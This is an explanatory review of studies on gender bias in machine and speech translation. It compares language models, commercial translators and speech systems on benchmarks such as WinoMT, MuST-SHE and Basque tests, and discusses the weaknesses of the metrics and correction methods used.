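In a decoder-only model, each word's representation can draw only on the words before it. In "The doctor finished her shift", the representation of "doctor" therefore can't include information from "her", as it could in an encoder, so the model has to use the pronoun when it produces the Spanish article.

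Large language models also learn from far more text than earlier translation systems do, and most of it is in a single language rather than in translated pairs. The additional text contains more examples of rare feminine forms, but also more sentences that use the masculine for people in general. Developers then train the model on requests paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning.

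A user can also put context or a request about gender into the prompt. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, measured how much this helps Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used the *MT-GenEval* sentences whose gender cue is in the previous sentence. A translation counted as correct only if it contained a word of the correct gender and none of the wrong gender. Averaged over eight languages, accuracy was 47.0% with the sentence alone, 67.5% with the surrounding paragraph and 72.9% with an explicit instruction. True accuracy is probably higher, because the scoring can mistake an unrelated "le" for a masculine form.

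Even when a sentence already indicated the person's gender, repeating it in the instruction raised Gemma's accuracy from 59.2% to 65.2%. Gemma evidently did not make full use of the cues in the sentences.

### Llama-based models and older translation systems

In 2026, Manna and colleagues compared three decoder-only models with the three encoder-decoder systems they had tested in 2025. The first three share one design and have 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 is a general language model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on single-language and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning on translation tasks. All three received the same short request to translate WinoMT sentences into Italian, with no examples.

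The table gives the percentage of correct genders. The last column counts a pair of sentences as correct only if the model gets both the "he" and the "she" version right.

| Model | Design | All sentences | "He" | "She" | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Decoder only | 48.9 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | Decoder only | 47.4 | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | Decoder only | 58.6 | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 |
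| OPUS-MT | Encoder-decoder | 42.6 | 70.1 | 20.6 | 6.1 |
| NLLB-200 | Encoder-decoder | 57.0 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 30.2 |
| mBART | Encoder-decoder | 60.9 | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 |

Llama 2 and TowerBase did barely better than a system that always used the masculine, which would score 47%. TowerInstruct was the best of the six for "she", but mBART, a smaller and older model, scored slightly higher overall and on pairs.

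That lead is too small to mean much. The scoring program found no gender in 12.8% of TowerInstruct's translations and counted them as errors. If those translations were excluded, TowerInstruct's overall accuracy would be 67%. The 2026 paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for mBART.

Manna and colleagues cite earlier research to explain why the larger language models did not do better. In that research, decoder-only models were worse at using context to tell word meanings apart. The one-way flow of information in these models might contribute to this weakness. But the six models also differ in size and training, and the results vary greatly within each design. mBART got six times as many pairs right as OPUS-MT, and TowerInstruct got three times as many right as TowerBase. Training seems to matter more here than whether a model has an encoder.

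### Prior Bias

Manna and colleagues also measured which gender a model assumes when the source gives none. They replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they", so that "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair" became "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". The usual aligner and tagger then determined the gender of the Italian word for the developer. If N_M is the number of masculine translations and N_F the number of feminine ones,

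masculine Prior Bias = N_M / (N_M + N_F).

The result was 85.3% for Llama 2, 85.6% for TowerBase and 75.2% for TowerInstruct. The paper gives no such figures for the encoder-decoder systems, so it doesn't show whether their default is weaker or stronger.

Prior Bias is measured by counting finished translations, which can exaggerate a system's mild preference if the system always chooses the more probable form. Despite its name, it is therefore not the prior probability in Bayes' rule.

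Prior Bias also excludes translations in which the program finds no gender, so a model that avoided gender in half the sentences would get no credit for it. The measure captures the masculine default but not stereotyping. Because WinoMT has similar numbers of men's and women's occupations, a system that relied entirely on stereotypes would score about 50%, the same as one that chose at random.

### What instruction tuning changes

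Instruction tuning more than doubled accuracy for "she" but lowered it for "he" by 5.5 points. Manna and colleagues call this a redistribution rather than a uniform improvement.

| Model | Men's occupation, "he" | Women's occupation, "he" | Women's occupation, "she" | Men's occupation, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90.2 | 70.2 | 39.5 | 9.9 |
| TowerBase | 88.5 | 64.7 | 41.9 | 8.4 |
| TowerInstruct | 86.5 | 58.4 | 65.4 | 40.9 |

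Instruction tuning greatly weakened TowerBase's masculine default but barely reduced its stereotyping. On average, TowerBase was 51 points more accurate for "he" than for "she" before tuning and 19 points more accurate after, compared with 34 for mBART. The model was also more accurate on sentences that match gender stereotypes than on those that go against them, and this gap fell only from 29 points to 26.

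After tuning, the model adapted better to the pronoun in men's occupations. TowerBase got both versions right for only about 44 pairs with such occupations, and TowerInstruct for about 288. Manna and colleagues don't know which part of the tuning was responsible. Since the tuning consisted of translation tasks, the improvement may have come from good translations among the examples as much as from learning to follow instructions.

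In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found a similar change outside translation. They studied copies of OLMo 3 7B that its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released from each stage of training. The copies wrote 9,600 English stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that did not specify the worker's gender. After the first stage of instruction tuning, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high as before. Two later stages, which trained the model on preferred answers and then on tasks with checkable solutions, raised the ratio to 2.77 and then 3.14. Occupational stereotypes persisted throughout.

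The corresponding ratio for TowerBase and TowerInstruct, calculated from their Prior Bias, is about 2. All three OLMo ratios compare a tuned version with the untuned model, which needed a differently worded prompt, so the wording may explain part of the difference. The text used for the first stage contained only 7.7% more female than male words, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the shift.

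The two models nevertheless differed widely in the genders they produced. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, OLMo's stories contained a higher share of women than the US workforce does, while three quarters of TowerInstruct's translations were still masculine. A model that often writes about women in English stories may well use masculine forms in Italian, where the masculine is also the conventional form for people in general.

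### Newer language models and commercial translators

Llama 2 and Tower are small and old by the standards of 2026. Xu, Mendes and Hsu tested more recent models in a paper published in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026). They wrote 495 Chinese sentences about 45 occupations, then had two commercial translators and six language models translate them into European Portuguese. Chinese occupation nouns don't show gender, but the written pronouns for "he" and "she" differ.

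Each system translated 45 sentences with no gender cue and 360 with a pronoun. Half of the pronoun sentences had a more complex structure, and the pronoun could come before or after the occupation. The second column of the table shows the average of the published results for all pronoun sentences, and the last two columns cover only complex sentences with "she".

| System | No cue: masculine | All pronouns: correct | "She" after the occupation: correct | "She" before the occupation: correct |
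|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 82.2% | 85.8% | 28.9% | 80.0% |
| DeepL | 86.7% | 88.9% | 24.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.1% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 92.8% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| Ministral-14B | 77.8% | 84.4% | 91.1% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.7% | 83.1% | 62.2% | 28.9% |

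GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 made almost no mistakes when a pronoun showed the gender. TowerInstruct's results were very different, but its tests also used different languages and sentences.

Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the sentences with pronouns and found that the odds of a correct gender were 2.17 times as high for language models as for the commercial translators. That figure is an average across language models that differed widely in accuracy. Llama 3.3 and Ministral were less accurate on gender than both Google Translate and DeepL.

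Xu and colleagues suggest that a pronoun before the occupation helps because systems process text from left to right. The average results fit this explanation, but the results for individual systems don't. In complex sentences with "she", the earlier pronoun helped the commercial translators, but Llama and Ministral did much worse with it. Processing order can't be the whole explanation, because Llama processes text strictly from left to right.

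Although the large language models followed pronouns better, they were no less likely to use masculine forms when a sentence had no pronoun to indicate gender. In those sentences, GPT-5.2 used masculine forms as often as Google Translate, and Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek used them more often than either commercial translator. Only one of the 360 translations of sentences without a gender cue gave both genders, and it came from GPT-5.2. With 45 sentences per system, differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful, but all eight systems clearly used masculine forms more often than feminine ones.

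### TED talks in Italian

The same contrast appears in more natural text. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti compared TowerInstruct-7B with mBART on English sentences from TED talks. A linguist tagged each mention of a person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. In the Italian, the linguist tagged only words whose grammar shows a gender, such as articles, adjectives and participles. Each tag has a number identifying the person, so a script could compare the tags across the two languages.

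Of the 1,559 English tags, 909 were ambiguous, mostly because words such as "I" and "you" don't reveal gender. The table shows the results for the people the script could match.

| English | Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Masculine | Feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Feminine | Feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Feminine | Masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Ambiguous | Masculine | 215 | 221 |
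| Ambiguous | Feminine | 35 | 29 |

When the English referred to a woman and the Italian translation marked gender, the large language model TowerInstruct used the masculine in 7% of cases, compared with 22% for the earlier system mBART. When the English did not specify the person's gender, the rates were similar, at 86% for TowerInstruct and 88% for mBART.

*ConGA* also reports precision and recall, which make the translations look much worse than the counts in the table do. Precision is the number of correct matches divided by all Italian tags of that gender, and recall is the same number divided by all English tags of that gender. For TowerInstruct, precision was 31.8% for the masculine and 49.5% for the feminine, and recall was 48.6% for the masculine and 35.4% for the feminine. TowerInstruct misgendered fewer men than its masculine recall suggests, because recall also falls when the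 Italian correctly leaves a person's gender unmarked, for instance by dropping a pronoun. Masculine precision also falls whenever the Italian uses a masculine form for a person of ambiguous gender. The counts are easier to interpret, though the errors are few and only one linguist did the tagging.

A model can use different genders for the same person within one sentence. In translating "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct described the person as "asciutta" ("dry", feminine) and then as "il bravo" (roughly "the good one", masculine). mBART used the masculine "secco" for "dry" and avoided gender in the second half of the sentence.

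### Occupations translated from Basque

In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez introduce two tests for Basque. The first, WinoMTeus, adapts WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences in which every occupation is gender-neutral. GPT-4o drafted the translations, and the researchers corrected them and adjusted details such as currencies to the Basque setting.

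Fifteen systems translated the sentences into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. Claude Sonnet 4 then extracted the occupations and their articles, with 95.5% accuracy in a check of 100 sentences. The article or the ending of the noun showed the gender. The researchers compared the results for each occupation with the share of women in it, using July 2025 figures from the Basque public employment service. The table gives the correlation for eight of the systems.

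| System | Type | Into Spanish | Into French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Language model | 0.487 | 0.424 |
| NLLB-200 3.3B | Translation model | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | Language model adapted to Basque | 0.409 | 0.352 |
| Google Translate | Commercial translator | 0.390 | 0.359 |
| MADLAD-400 3B | Translation model | 0.385 | 0.195 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Language model | 0.259 | 0.275 |
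| Llama 3.1 70B | Language model | 0.215 | 0.254 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Language model | 0.191 | 0.166 |

The language models are at both ends of the range. Adapting Llama 3.1 to Basque helped, since the resulting model, Latxa, had clearly higher correlations than the original.

The correlation is not a sound basis for ranking the systems by bias, because a system can have a high correlation by stereotyping, using feminine forms mainly for women's occupations, or a low one by making almost everyone masculine. The latter may explain Claude Sonnet 4's low correlation, as it was among the systems that most overused the masculine for housekeepers.

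All the systems favoured masculine forms in both languages. To measure by how much, the researchers used GRAPE, the measure by Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues. As they describe it, the masculine score is

GRAPE-M = (masculine share of translations / men's share of the occupation) − 1,

so 0 means that the shares are equal, and 1 that the masculine is twice as common as it should be. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, yet the score for housekeepers was 23.4 in Spanish. This implies that about 85% of the translations were masculine. Tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers, who are also mostly women, had scores between 5.9 and 12.4. (The score for cashiers implies a masculine share slightly above 100%, so the published figures are not fully consistent.)

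Nursing was the only occupation that several systems consistently put in the feminine, with feminine GRAPE scores of 0.18 in Spanish and 0.16 in French. The researchers call these scores very weak because they are close to zero, but the highest possible score depends on the share of women in the occupation. If 85% of nurses are women, a system that made every nurse a woman would score 1/0.85 − 1, or 0.18. A small score for nurses can therefore be consistent with complete stereotyping, and GRAPE scores are hard to compare across occupations.

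### Translation into Basque

The second test, FLORES+Gender, covers the reverse direction, into Basque. It contains 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from news and reference texts, each in a masculine and a feminine version. Basque rarely has to show the person's gender, so the test checks whether a system translates the rest of the sentence equally well for both versions. The researchers scored the translations with chrF++, which compares their short sequences of characters and words with those in a human translation, and TER, which counts the edits needed to match the human translation.

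The differences between the masculine and feminine versions were small. When translating from Spanish, systems scored between 0.49 chrF++ points lower and 0.43 points higher on the masculine versions than on the feminine ones. From English, they scored between 1.50 points lower (NLLB-200) and 0.01 points higher (Google Translate). Five of the 60 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. Language models did not stand out from the other systems, although Claude Sonnet 4 did significantly better on the feminine versions of the English sentences by one of the two measures.

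These gaps are much smaller than the 9.6-point BLEU gap between masculine and feminine versions in *MT-GenEval*, where the systems translated from English into languages that mark gender. The systems and scores differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that these systems have much more trouble producing feminine forms than understanding sentences about women.

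The clearest pattern in translation from Spanish was that NLLB-200 and two Basque services, Itzuli and Elia, did better on sentences that used the masculine as a general form, such as "los investigadores" ("the researchers"), than on the same sentences with the feminine "las investigadoras". The masculine versions are more typical of Spanish text, so the systems were probably trained on more of them.

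### Tests outside translation

In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) gave six language models everyday French questions and instructions that did not concern particular people. They counted the masculine generics (masculine forms used for mixed groups or for people of unknown gender) in the French answers, but did not test translation. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3, all of which newer models have since replaced.

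On average, 27.6% of the answers contained a masculine generic when the prompt did not, and 78.6% when it did. Much of this difference arises because a prompt with a masculine generic is about people, so the answer is too. Among answers that mentioned people, between about 69% and 76% contained a masculine generic even when the prompt had none. The prompt still had some influence, as masculine generics rose from 54–59% of all nouns for people to 77–80% when the prompt contained one.

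Masculine generics had slightly higher shares in two collections of answers by French speakers (61% and 65%) than in the models' answers, so by this measure the models did not use them more than people do. In every model's answers, inclusive forms such as "vendeur(euse)" ("seller") made up less than 1% of the nouns for people. Doyen and Todirascu found neopronouns only in answers that explained them. A translation system based on one of these models would probably favor the masculine for an ambiguous English "student" too, but the study can't show how strongly, because a translator has to follow a source text.

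*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) compares ten more recent language models, again without testing translation. It measures how often each model attributes a stereotypically feminine or masculine phrase to the opposite gender, with 0 meaning never. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.12 for both kinds of phrase, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.10 and 0.09, so both models stereotyped women and men about equally, and fairly strongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.31 for feminine phrases but only 0.01 for masculine ones, meaning it attributed feminine phrases to men much more often than masculine phrases to women. Mistral Small 4 had the opposite tendency.

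Because of these differences, predicting one model's translations from another's is risky. Nobody appears to have published a translation test like that of Xu and colleagues for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or anything newer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used pronoun cues almost perfectly, so their successors probably also handle simple cues well, but that is no reason to expect a weaker masculine default.

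## How translation treats the gender of the speaker or writer

The English sentence "I am tired" does not show the speaker's gender. In Spanish a man says "Estoy cansado" and a woman "Estoy cansada", so a translator has to know the gender or guess it. French, Italian, Portuguese and Greek also mark the speaker's gender on adjectives and some verb forms. Czech marks it in the past tense, where "I was" is "byl jsem" for a man and "byla jsem" for a woman. German marks it only on some nouns, so "Ich bin müde" ("I am tired") is the same for everyone.

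A human translator can usually look up who the speaker or author is, but a system that translates single sentences has to fall back on its masculine default or on stereotypes. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) presents a test for this, in which systems translate first-person English sentences that match stereotypes about women or men into Slavic languages. If p_m is the share of masculine translations for the male stereotypes and p_f the share for the female ones, the stereotype rate is

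f_s = p_m − p_f.

Like ΔS in WinoMT, this rate misses a masculine default, so the test also records how often the translations are masculine overall.

### Telling the system who is speaking

One remedy is to tell the system the speaker's gender. Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, did this with the proceedings of the European Parliament, matching the recorded name of each speaker with data on the members' gender and age. Men had spoken 67.39% of the sentences in the English–French part.

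"Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation" compares two systems for translating from English into each of ten languages. One is an ordinary system, and the other receives the speaker's gender as an extra word, as in "FEMALE Madam President, as a...". The second system can use this tag to choose between the French masculine "heureux" and feminine "heureuse" ("happy"). The table gives the BLEU scores, with an asterisk for statistically significant changes.

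| Language | Adjectives or verbs agree with the speaker | Without tag | With tag | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Yes | 37.82 | 39.26 | +1.44* |
| Italian | Yes | 31.46 | 31.75 | +0.29* |
| Portuguese | Yes | 36.11 | 36.33 | +0.22 |
| Greek | Yes | 31.38 | 31.54 | +0.16 |
| Spanish | Yes | 42.47 | 42.28 | −0.19 |
| Danish | No | 36.69 | 37.00 | +0.31* |
| Dutch | No | 28.35 | 28.22 | −0.13 |
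| German | No | 28.28 | 28.05 | −0.23 |
| Swedish | No | 35.42 | 35.19 | −0.23 |
| Finnish | No | 21.82 | 21.35 | −0.47* |

The results roughly fit the expectation that a gender tag helps when the target language's grammar marks the speaker's gender, but Spanish and Danish are exceptions, and only the French gain is large.

Even in French, better agreement probably explains little of the gain. If it were the main reason, sentences with "I" should have benefited most. The tag raised BLEU by 1.22 points on women's sentences overall and by 1.25 on those with "I". On men's sentences, the gains were 1.13 and 0.66. Vanmassenhove and colleagues also attribute much of the improvement to word choice. The tagged system more often picked the same synonym as the human translator, such as "remarques" instead of "commentaires" for "comments". It still made some agreement errors, such as using the masculine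 form of "embarrassed" for a woman.

A gender tag can affect word choice in unwanted ways. French "je crois" and "je pense" can both translate "I think", but "je crois" expresses more confidence. In the parliamentary data, "crois" was the 303rd most frequent word among men and the 373rd among women, while "pense" ranked about the same for both. A tagged system could learn this difference and make a woman sound less sure than a man who said the same thing in English. Vanmassenhove and colleagues discuss individual examples of changed wording but do not count how often the tag had this effect.

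### What translation does to a writer's style

Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016), in *Personalized Machine Translation*, tested how well signs of an author's gender in word choice and sentence structure survive translation. They trained classifiers to predict the speaker's gender from blocks of about 1,000 words. To reduce the influence of topic, the classifiers used only function words, such as "also" and "must", and sequences of three part-of-speech tags. Half of the blocks were by women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

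The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent. The last column shows the better of two designs for phrase-based systems with separate components for women's and men's text.

| Text | Original | Human translation | Ordinary machine translation | Gender-specific machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, French to English | 81.4 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| Parliament, German to English | 76.1 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 76.6 |
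| Parliament, English to French | 77.3 | 56.5 | 60.1 | 65.3 |
| Parliament, English to German | 77.1 | 59.7 | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| TED talks, English to French | 80.4 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 77.7 |

Machine translation made the speaker's gender harder to recognise, but in the parliamentary text human translation obscured it more. Rabinovich and colleagues suggest that heavy editing of the proceedings and the translators' own styles may explain this. Some loss of an author's style therefore seems normal in both human and machine translation.

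The gender-specific systems appear to restore the lost information while lowering BLEU by at most about 0.3 points. But different versions of the system translated women's and men's sentences, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the version instead of the speaker's style. The translations from German were even slightly easier to classify than the German originals, which would be unlikely if the systems only preserved the speaker's style.

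In one example, a system exaggerated the speaker's gender. A man said "vraiment" in French, which both the human translator and the ordinary system translated as "really". The system for men translated it as "exactly", because that word is more typical of men's English.

Rabinovich and colleagues also found that the words typical of each gender differ between languages, and that translations mostly keep the pattern of the source language. For example, "must" was more typical of men in speeches originally given in English, but more typical of women in English translated from French, because French women used "doit" and "doivent" ("must") more often. A classifier trained on original English would treat "must" in a French woman's translated speech as a sign that the speaker was a man.

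### Reviews that read as older and more male

That problem matters for a widely cited claim about commercial translation. *You Sound Just Like Your Father* (Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari, 2020) used about 400 Trustpilot reviews in each of five languages, with nearly equal numbers by women and men. Google, Bing and DeepL translated the English reviews into the other four languages, and the others into English.

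For each language, they trained a classifier on about 5,000 other reviews to predict the writer's gender. They ran the original language's classifier on each original and the target language's classifier on each translation. The table gives the percentage of reviews that the classifiers attributed to women.

| Direction | Actual share of women | Original | Google | Bing | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
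| German to English | 50 | 48 | 37 | 35 | 35 |
| Italian to English | 48 | 47 | 37 | 43 | 36 |
| Dutch to English | 50 | 49 | 47 | 47 | 44 |
| French to English | 50 | 47 | 49 | 48 | 49 |
| English to German | 50 | 49 | 59 | 58 | 58 |
| English to Italian | 50 | 49 | 45 | 44 | 41 |
| English to Dutch | 50 | 49 | 40 | 43 | 40 |
| English to French | 50 | 49 | 49 | 52 | 54 |

Hovy and colleagues conclude that the systems make writers sound considerably more male, probably because their training text contains too much writing by men. The effect is large for translations from German and Italian into English, but the results for translations from English are mixed, as they acknowledge. The twelve figures average 48.6%, almost the same as for the English originals.

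Male-dominated training text does not easily explain the German results. English translations of German reviews were more often classified as written by men, but German translations of English reviews were more often classified as written by women. The opposite shifts would make sense if some features common in German reviews happen to be ones the English classifier associates with men, and some features of American reviews are ones the German classifier associates with women.

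The classifiers could easily have picked up such features, because they used sequences of two to six characters, which can identify products, companies and places as well as style. The English classifier was trained on American reviews, and a translated German review differs from those in many ways besides the writer's gender. It also shows traces of translation, and Rabinovich and colleagues found that the difference between original and translated English stands out more than the difference between women's and men's English.

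The classifiers were also weak, with F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.66 for gender. A weak classifier gives many reviews a score close to the dividing line, so a small shift in scores can move many of them across it. Suppose the scores for women's and men's reviews form two bell curves of equal width, and the classifier is right 62% of the time. Shifting every score by 0.4 standard deviations towards "male" would lower the share attributed to women from 50% to 35%. The same shift would lower it only to 46% for a classifier that is right 95% of the time.

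All three systems produced similar results, which Hovy and colleagues attribute to similar biases in the systems' training text. But a problem with the classifier would also affect the results for all three. Human translations of the same reviews would help separate the two explanations. If the English classifier also labelled those translations as male, machine translation could not be the cause.

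Some of the effect may still be real. If a system translates a woman's "I am satisfied" into Italian with the masculine "soddisfatto", the ending is a valid cue for the classifier to label the review as written by a man. Such endings can't explain the similar shift in Dutch, which doesn't have them.

The evidence on age has the same weaknesses. The age classifiers sorted writers into four groups with F1 scores between 0.45 and 0.53, and they assigned too many writers to the largest group both before and after translation. When Hovy and colleagues divided the writers by decade, the classifiers attributed too many of the English translations to people in their fifties. No human readers judged the reviews, so the study is better evidence that classifiers misclassify translated text than that people would find it older or more male.

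### Cues in the voice and cues in the words

In speech translation, the speaker's voice may provide a cue to gender that a written sentence lacks. A cascade system transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript, which does not preserve the voice. A direct system translates from the audio and can, in principle, use the voice to choose between the Spanish "cansado" and "cansada" (the masculine and feminine forms of "tired").

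In *Gender in Danger?*, Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) created MuST-SHE to compare the two designs. It contains 2,136 recorded passages from TED talks by 273 speakers, with transcripts and translations into Italian or French. They later added Spanish, and *FBK@IWSLT Test Suites Task* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) added German.

In the test's first category, only the speaker's voice indicates the correct gender, as in "I was born and brought up in Mumbai". In the second, the words indicate it, as in "She'd get together with two of her dearest friends". In about half of the passages in the second category, the speaker's gender differs from that of the person described, so a system that always relied on the voice would often choose the wrong gender.

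Each passage has a correct translation and a copy in which a linguist reversed the gender of the marked words. For a woman born in Mumbai, the correct Italian is "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" and the wrong version is "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai". The scoring program counts how many of the marked words in each version appear in the system's output.

Bentivogli and colleagues tested a direct system, a cascade, and a cascade that received a tag with the speaker's gender. The table, calculated from their scores, gives the percentage of words with the correct gender, counting only words that match one of the two versions.

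| Language | System | Cue in voice: women | Cue in voice: men | Cue in words: feminine | Cue in words: masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Direct | 50 | 87 | 66 | 83 |
| Italian | Cascade | 32 | 77 | 76 | 83 |
| Italian | Cascade with tag | 81 | 94 | 75 | 84 |
| French | Direct | 46 | 86 | 69 | 77 |
| French | Cascade | 35 | 79 | 78 | 80 |
| French | Cascade with tag | 88 | 93 | 79 | 80 |

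A system with no information about the speaker would use the masculine equally often for women and men, so its accuracy for the two would add up to about 100. The cascade's figures add up to 109 in Italian and 114 in French, perhaps because the topic is sometimes a clue to the speaker's gender. The direct system's figures add up to 137 and 132, so it made some use of the voice, but it still got about half of the words about female speakers wrong.

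Its training data may be part of the cause. To get more examples, Bentivogli and colleagues used the cascade's translation component to translate the transcripts of an English speech collection. That component had no access to the voices, so some of the new examples probably paired a woman's voice with masculine forms. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) similarly traces the masculine bias of large systems to machine-translated training data.

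When the words themselves indicated the gender, the direct system was worse than the cascade on feminine forms. It had been trained on far less text, and access to the voice did not help here. The gender tag hardly changed the cascade's accuracy on these passages, even though it often differed from the gender of the person described.

### How much gender the models keep

Newer systems don't necessarily make better use of the speaker's voice. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues) compares three direct systems on translation into Spanish, French and Italian. One is an encoder-decoder model trained only on TED talks. The other two, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, connect a pretrained speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, which converts the encoder's output into a form the translation model can use.

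They trained probes to predict the speaker's gender from the representations that reach the text-producing part of each system. The table shows the probes' average F1 score (guessing would score about 50) and the systems' accuracy on MuST-SHE words that describe the speaker. COMET measures general translation quality.

| System | Probe F1 | Correct gender: women | Correct gender: men | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
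| Encoder-decoder | 94.6 | 78.5% | 92.3% | 74.8 |
| ZeroSwot | 61.4 | 50.7% | 74.9% | 83.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 54.0 | 14.3% | 90.3% | 80.4 |

The system with the worst translations overall handled gender best. Most of ZeroSwot's loss of gender information happens in the adapter, where the probes' average score fell from 89.6 to 61.4. That is plausible because the adapter makes the representation of speech resemble that of written text, which has no information about the speaker's voice.

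The probes' scores almost perfectly predicted the translations' gender accuracy across the systems and languages (R² = 0.99). But the nine data points come from only three systems, which also differ in their training data. Another result suggests that adapters aren't the only reason for poor accuracy. The Conformer systems that Conti and colleagues tested have no adapter and were trained on the same TED collection as the encoder-decoder model, yet they were right for only 39% to 50% of feminine words.

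Conti and colleagues also studied which sounds the more accurate encoder-decoder model used. They hid small regions of the spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. They measured whether this made the model more likely to choose, for example, the masculine "diventato" ("become") over the feminine "diventata". Hiding between 1% and 20% of the most influential regions reversed the gender in 37% to 47% of cases across the systems and languages.

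In the cases that reversed, the model relied on the sound of first-person pronouns such as "I". It apparently linked the gendered word to the pronoun and used the speaker's voice there. Pitch, the most obvious difference between typical male and female voices, mattered less than the first two formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract.

The speaker's voice could also outweigh word frequencies in the training text. Of the 197 feminine words that this model produced in Spanish, 173 had a masculine form that was more common in that text.

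### Why a voice does not establish gender

Using the speaker's voice reduces errors for most women, but a voice is not reliable evidence of a person's gender. Fucci and colleagues say that a system using this method could misgender transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. There is also little recorded speech by non-binary people to train or test on. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* warns that relying only on the voice may be unsuitable, or even a problem, for some users.

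The gender labels in the TED data come from the pronouns speakers use for themselves, so a translation is correct if it matches the speaker's stated gender, whatever the voice sounds like. But a system could have a high average score and still make frequent errors for a small group of speakers whose voices are unusual for their gender.

A system that ignores the speaker's voice isn't neutral either. SeamlessM4T preserved the least information about the speaker's gender and used the masculine for about 86% of the words about women. A system that defaults to the masculine therefore misgenders most women. One that relies on the voice misgenders fewer people, but it may misgender the same people repeatedly.

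Asking speakers their gender, when practical, would avoid both problems. In the 2020 test, the cascade with a gender tag was also far more accurate for women than the direct system that used the voice. A person had assigned the tags by hand, so they were always right, and the result shows what reliable information about the speaker can achieve.

Some automatic evaluations assume that a speaker's voice is enough to determine their gender. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) instructs a model that scores MuST-SHE translations to determine the speaker's gender by listening to the voice, and to give a low score if the gender in the translation is "wrong or ambiguous". A translation that deliberately avoids gender would therefore lose points, even if the speaker preferred it.

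### A correction layer for Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati

Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati mark the speaker's gender on verbs. In Hindi, "I went" ends in "gaya" if a man is speaking and "gayi" if a woman is. In September 2026, researchers led by Chandresh Kumar Maurya at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore presented a tool called HGAST (Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation), which corrects these verbs after another system has translated English speech.

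Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) describes four steps:

1. The tool detects the speaker's gender from the voice.
2. It examines the structure of the sentence to find the verb form that is needed.
3. A language model, restricted to verified substitutions, replaces the wrong words.
4. A final check ensures that the meaning, grammar and structure are otherwise unchanged.

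The second step matters because not every Hindi verb agrees with the speaker. In "maine roti khayi" ("I ate bread"), the verb is feminine because "roti" is feminine, whatever the speaker's gender. A tool that made every verb match the speaker's gender would introduce new errors.

The existing translation system needs no retraining. Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports accuracy for female speakers of up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. These figures need to be read alongside the accuracy for men, since a tool that used feminine forms for every speaker would also score 100% for women.

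If HGAST's first step, gender detection, misclassifies a woman's voice as a man's, the system could replace a correct "gayi" with "gaya". But because detection is a separate step, a developer could presumably let users state their own gender instead.

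## Methods for correcting translations, and what they cost

HGAST corrects a translation after another system has produced it. Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the training text or the input sentence. Some of these methods lower general translation quality, and some correct one person's gender but change someone else's in the same sentence.

### Swapping genders in the training text

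If feminine forms are too rare in the training data, a developer can add a copy of each sentence with the gender reversed. In English, swapping words such as "he" and "she" is often enough. In Spanish, "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled") becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", which changes four words. A program that replaced only the noun would produce ungrammatical text.

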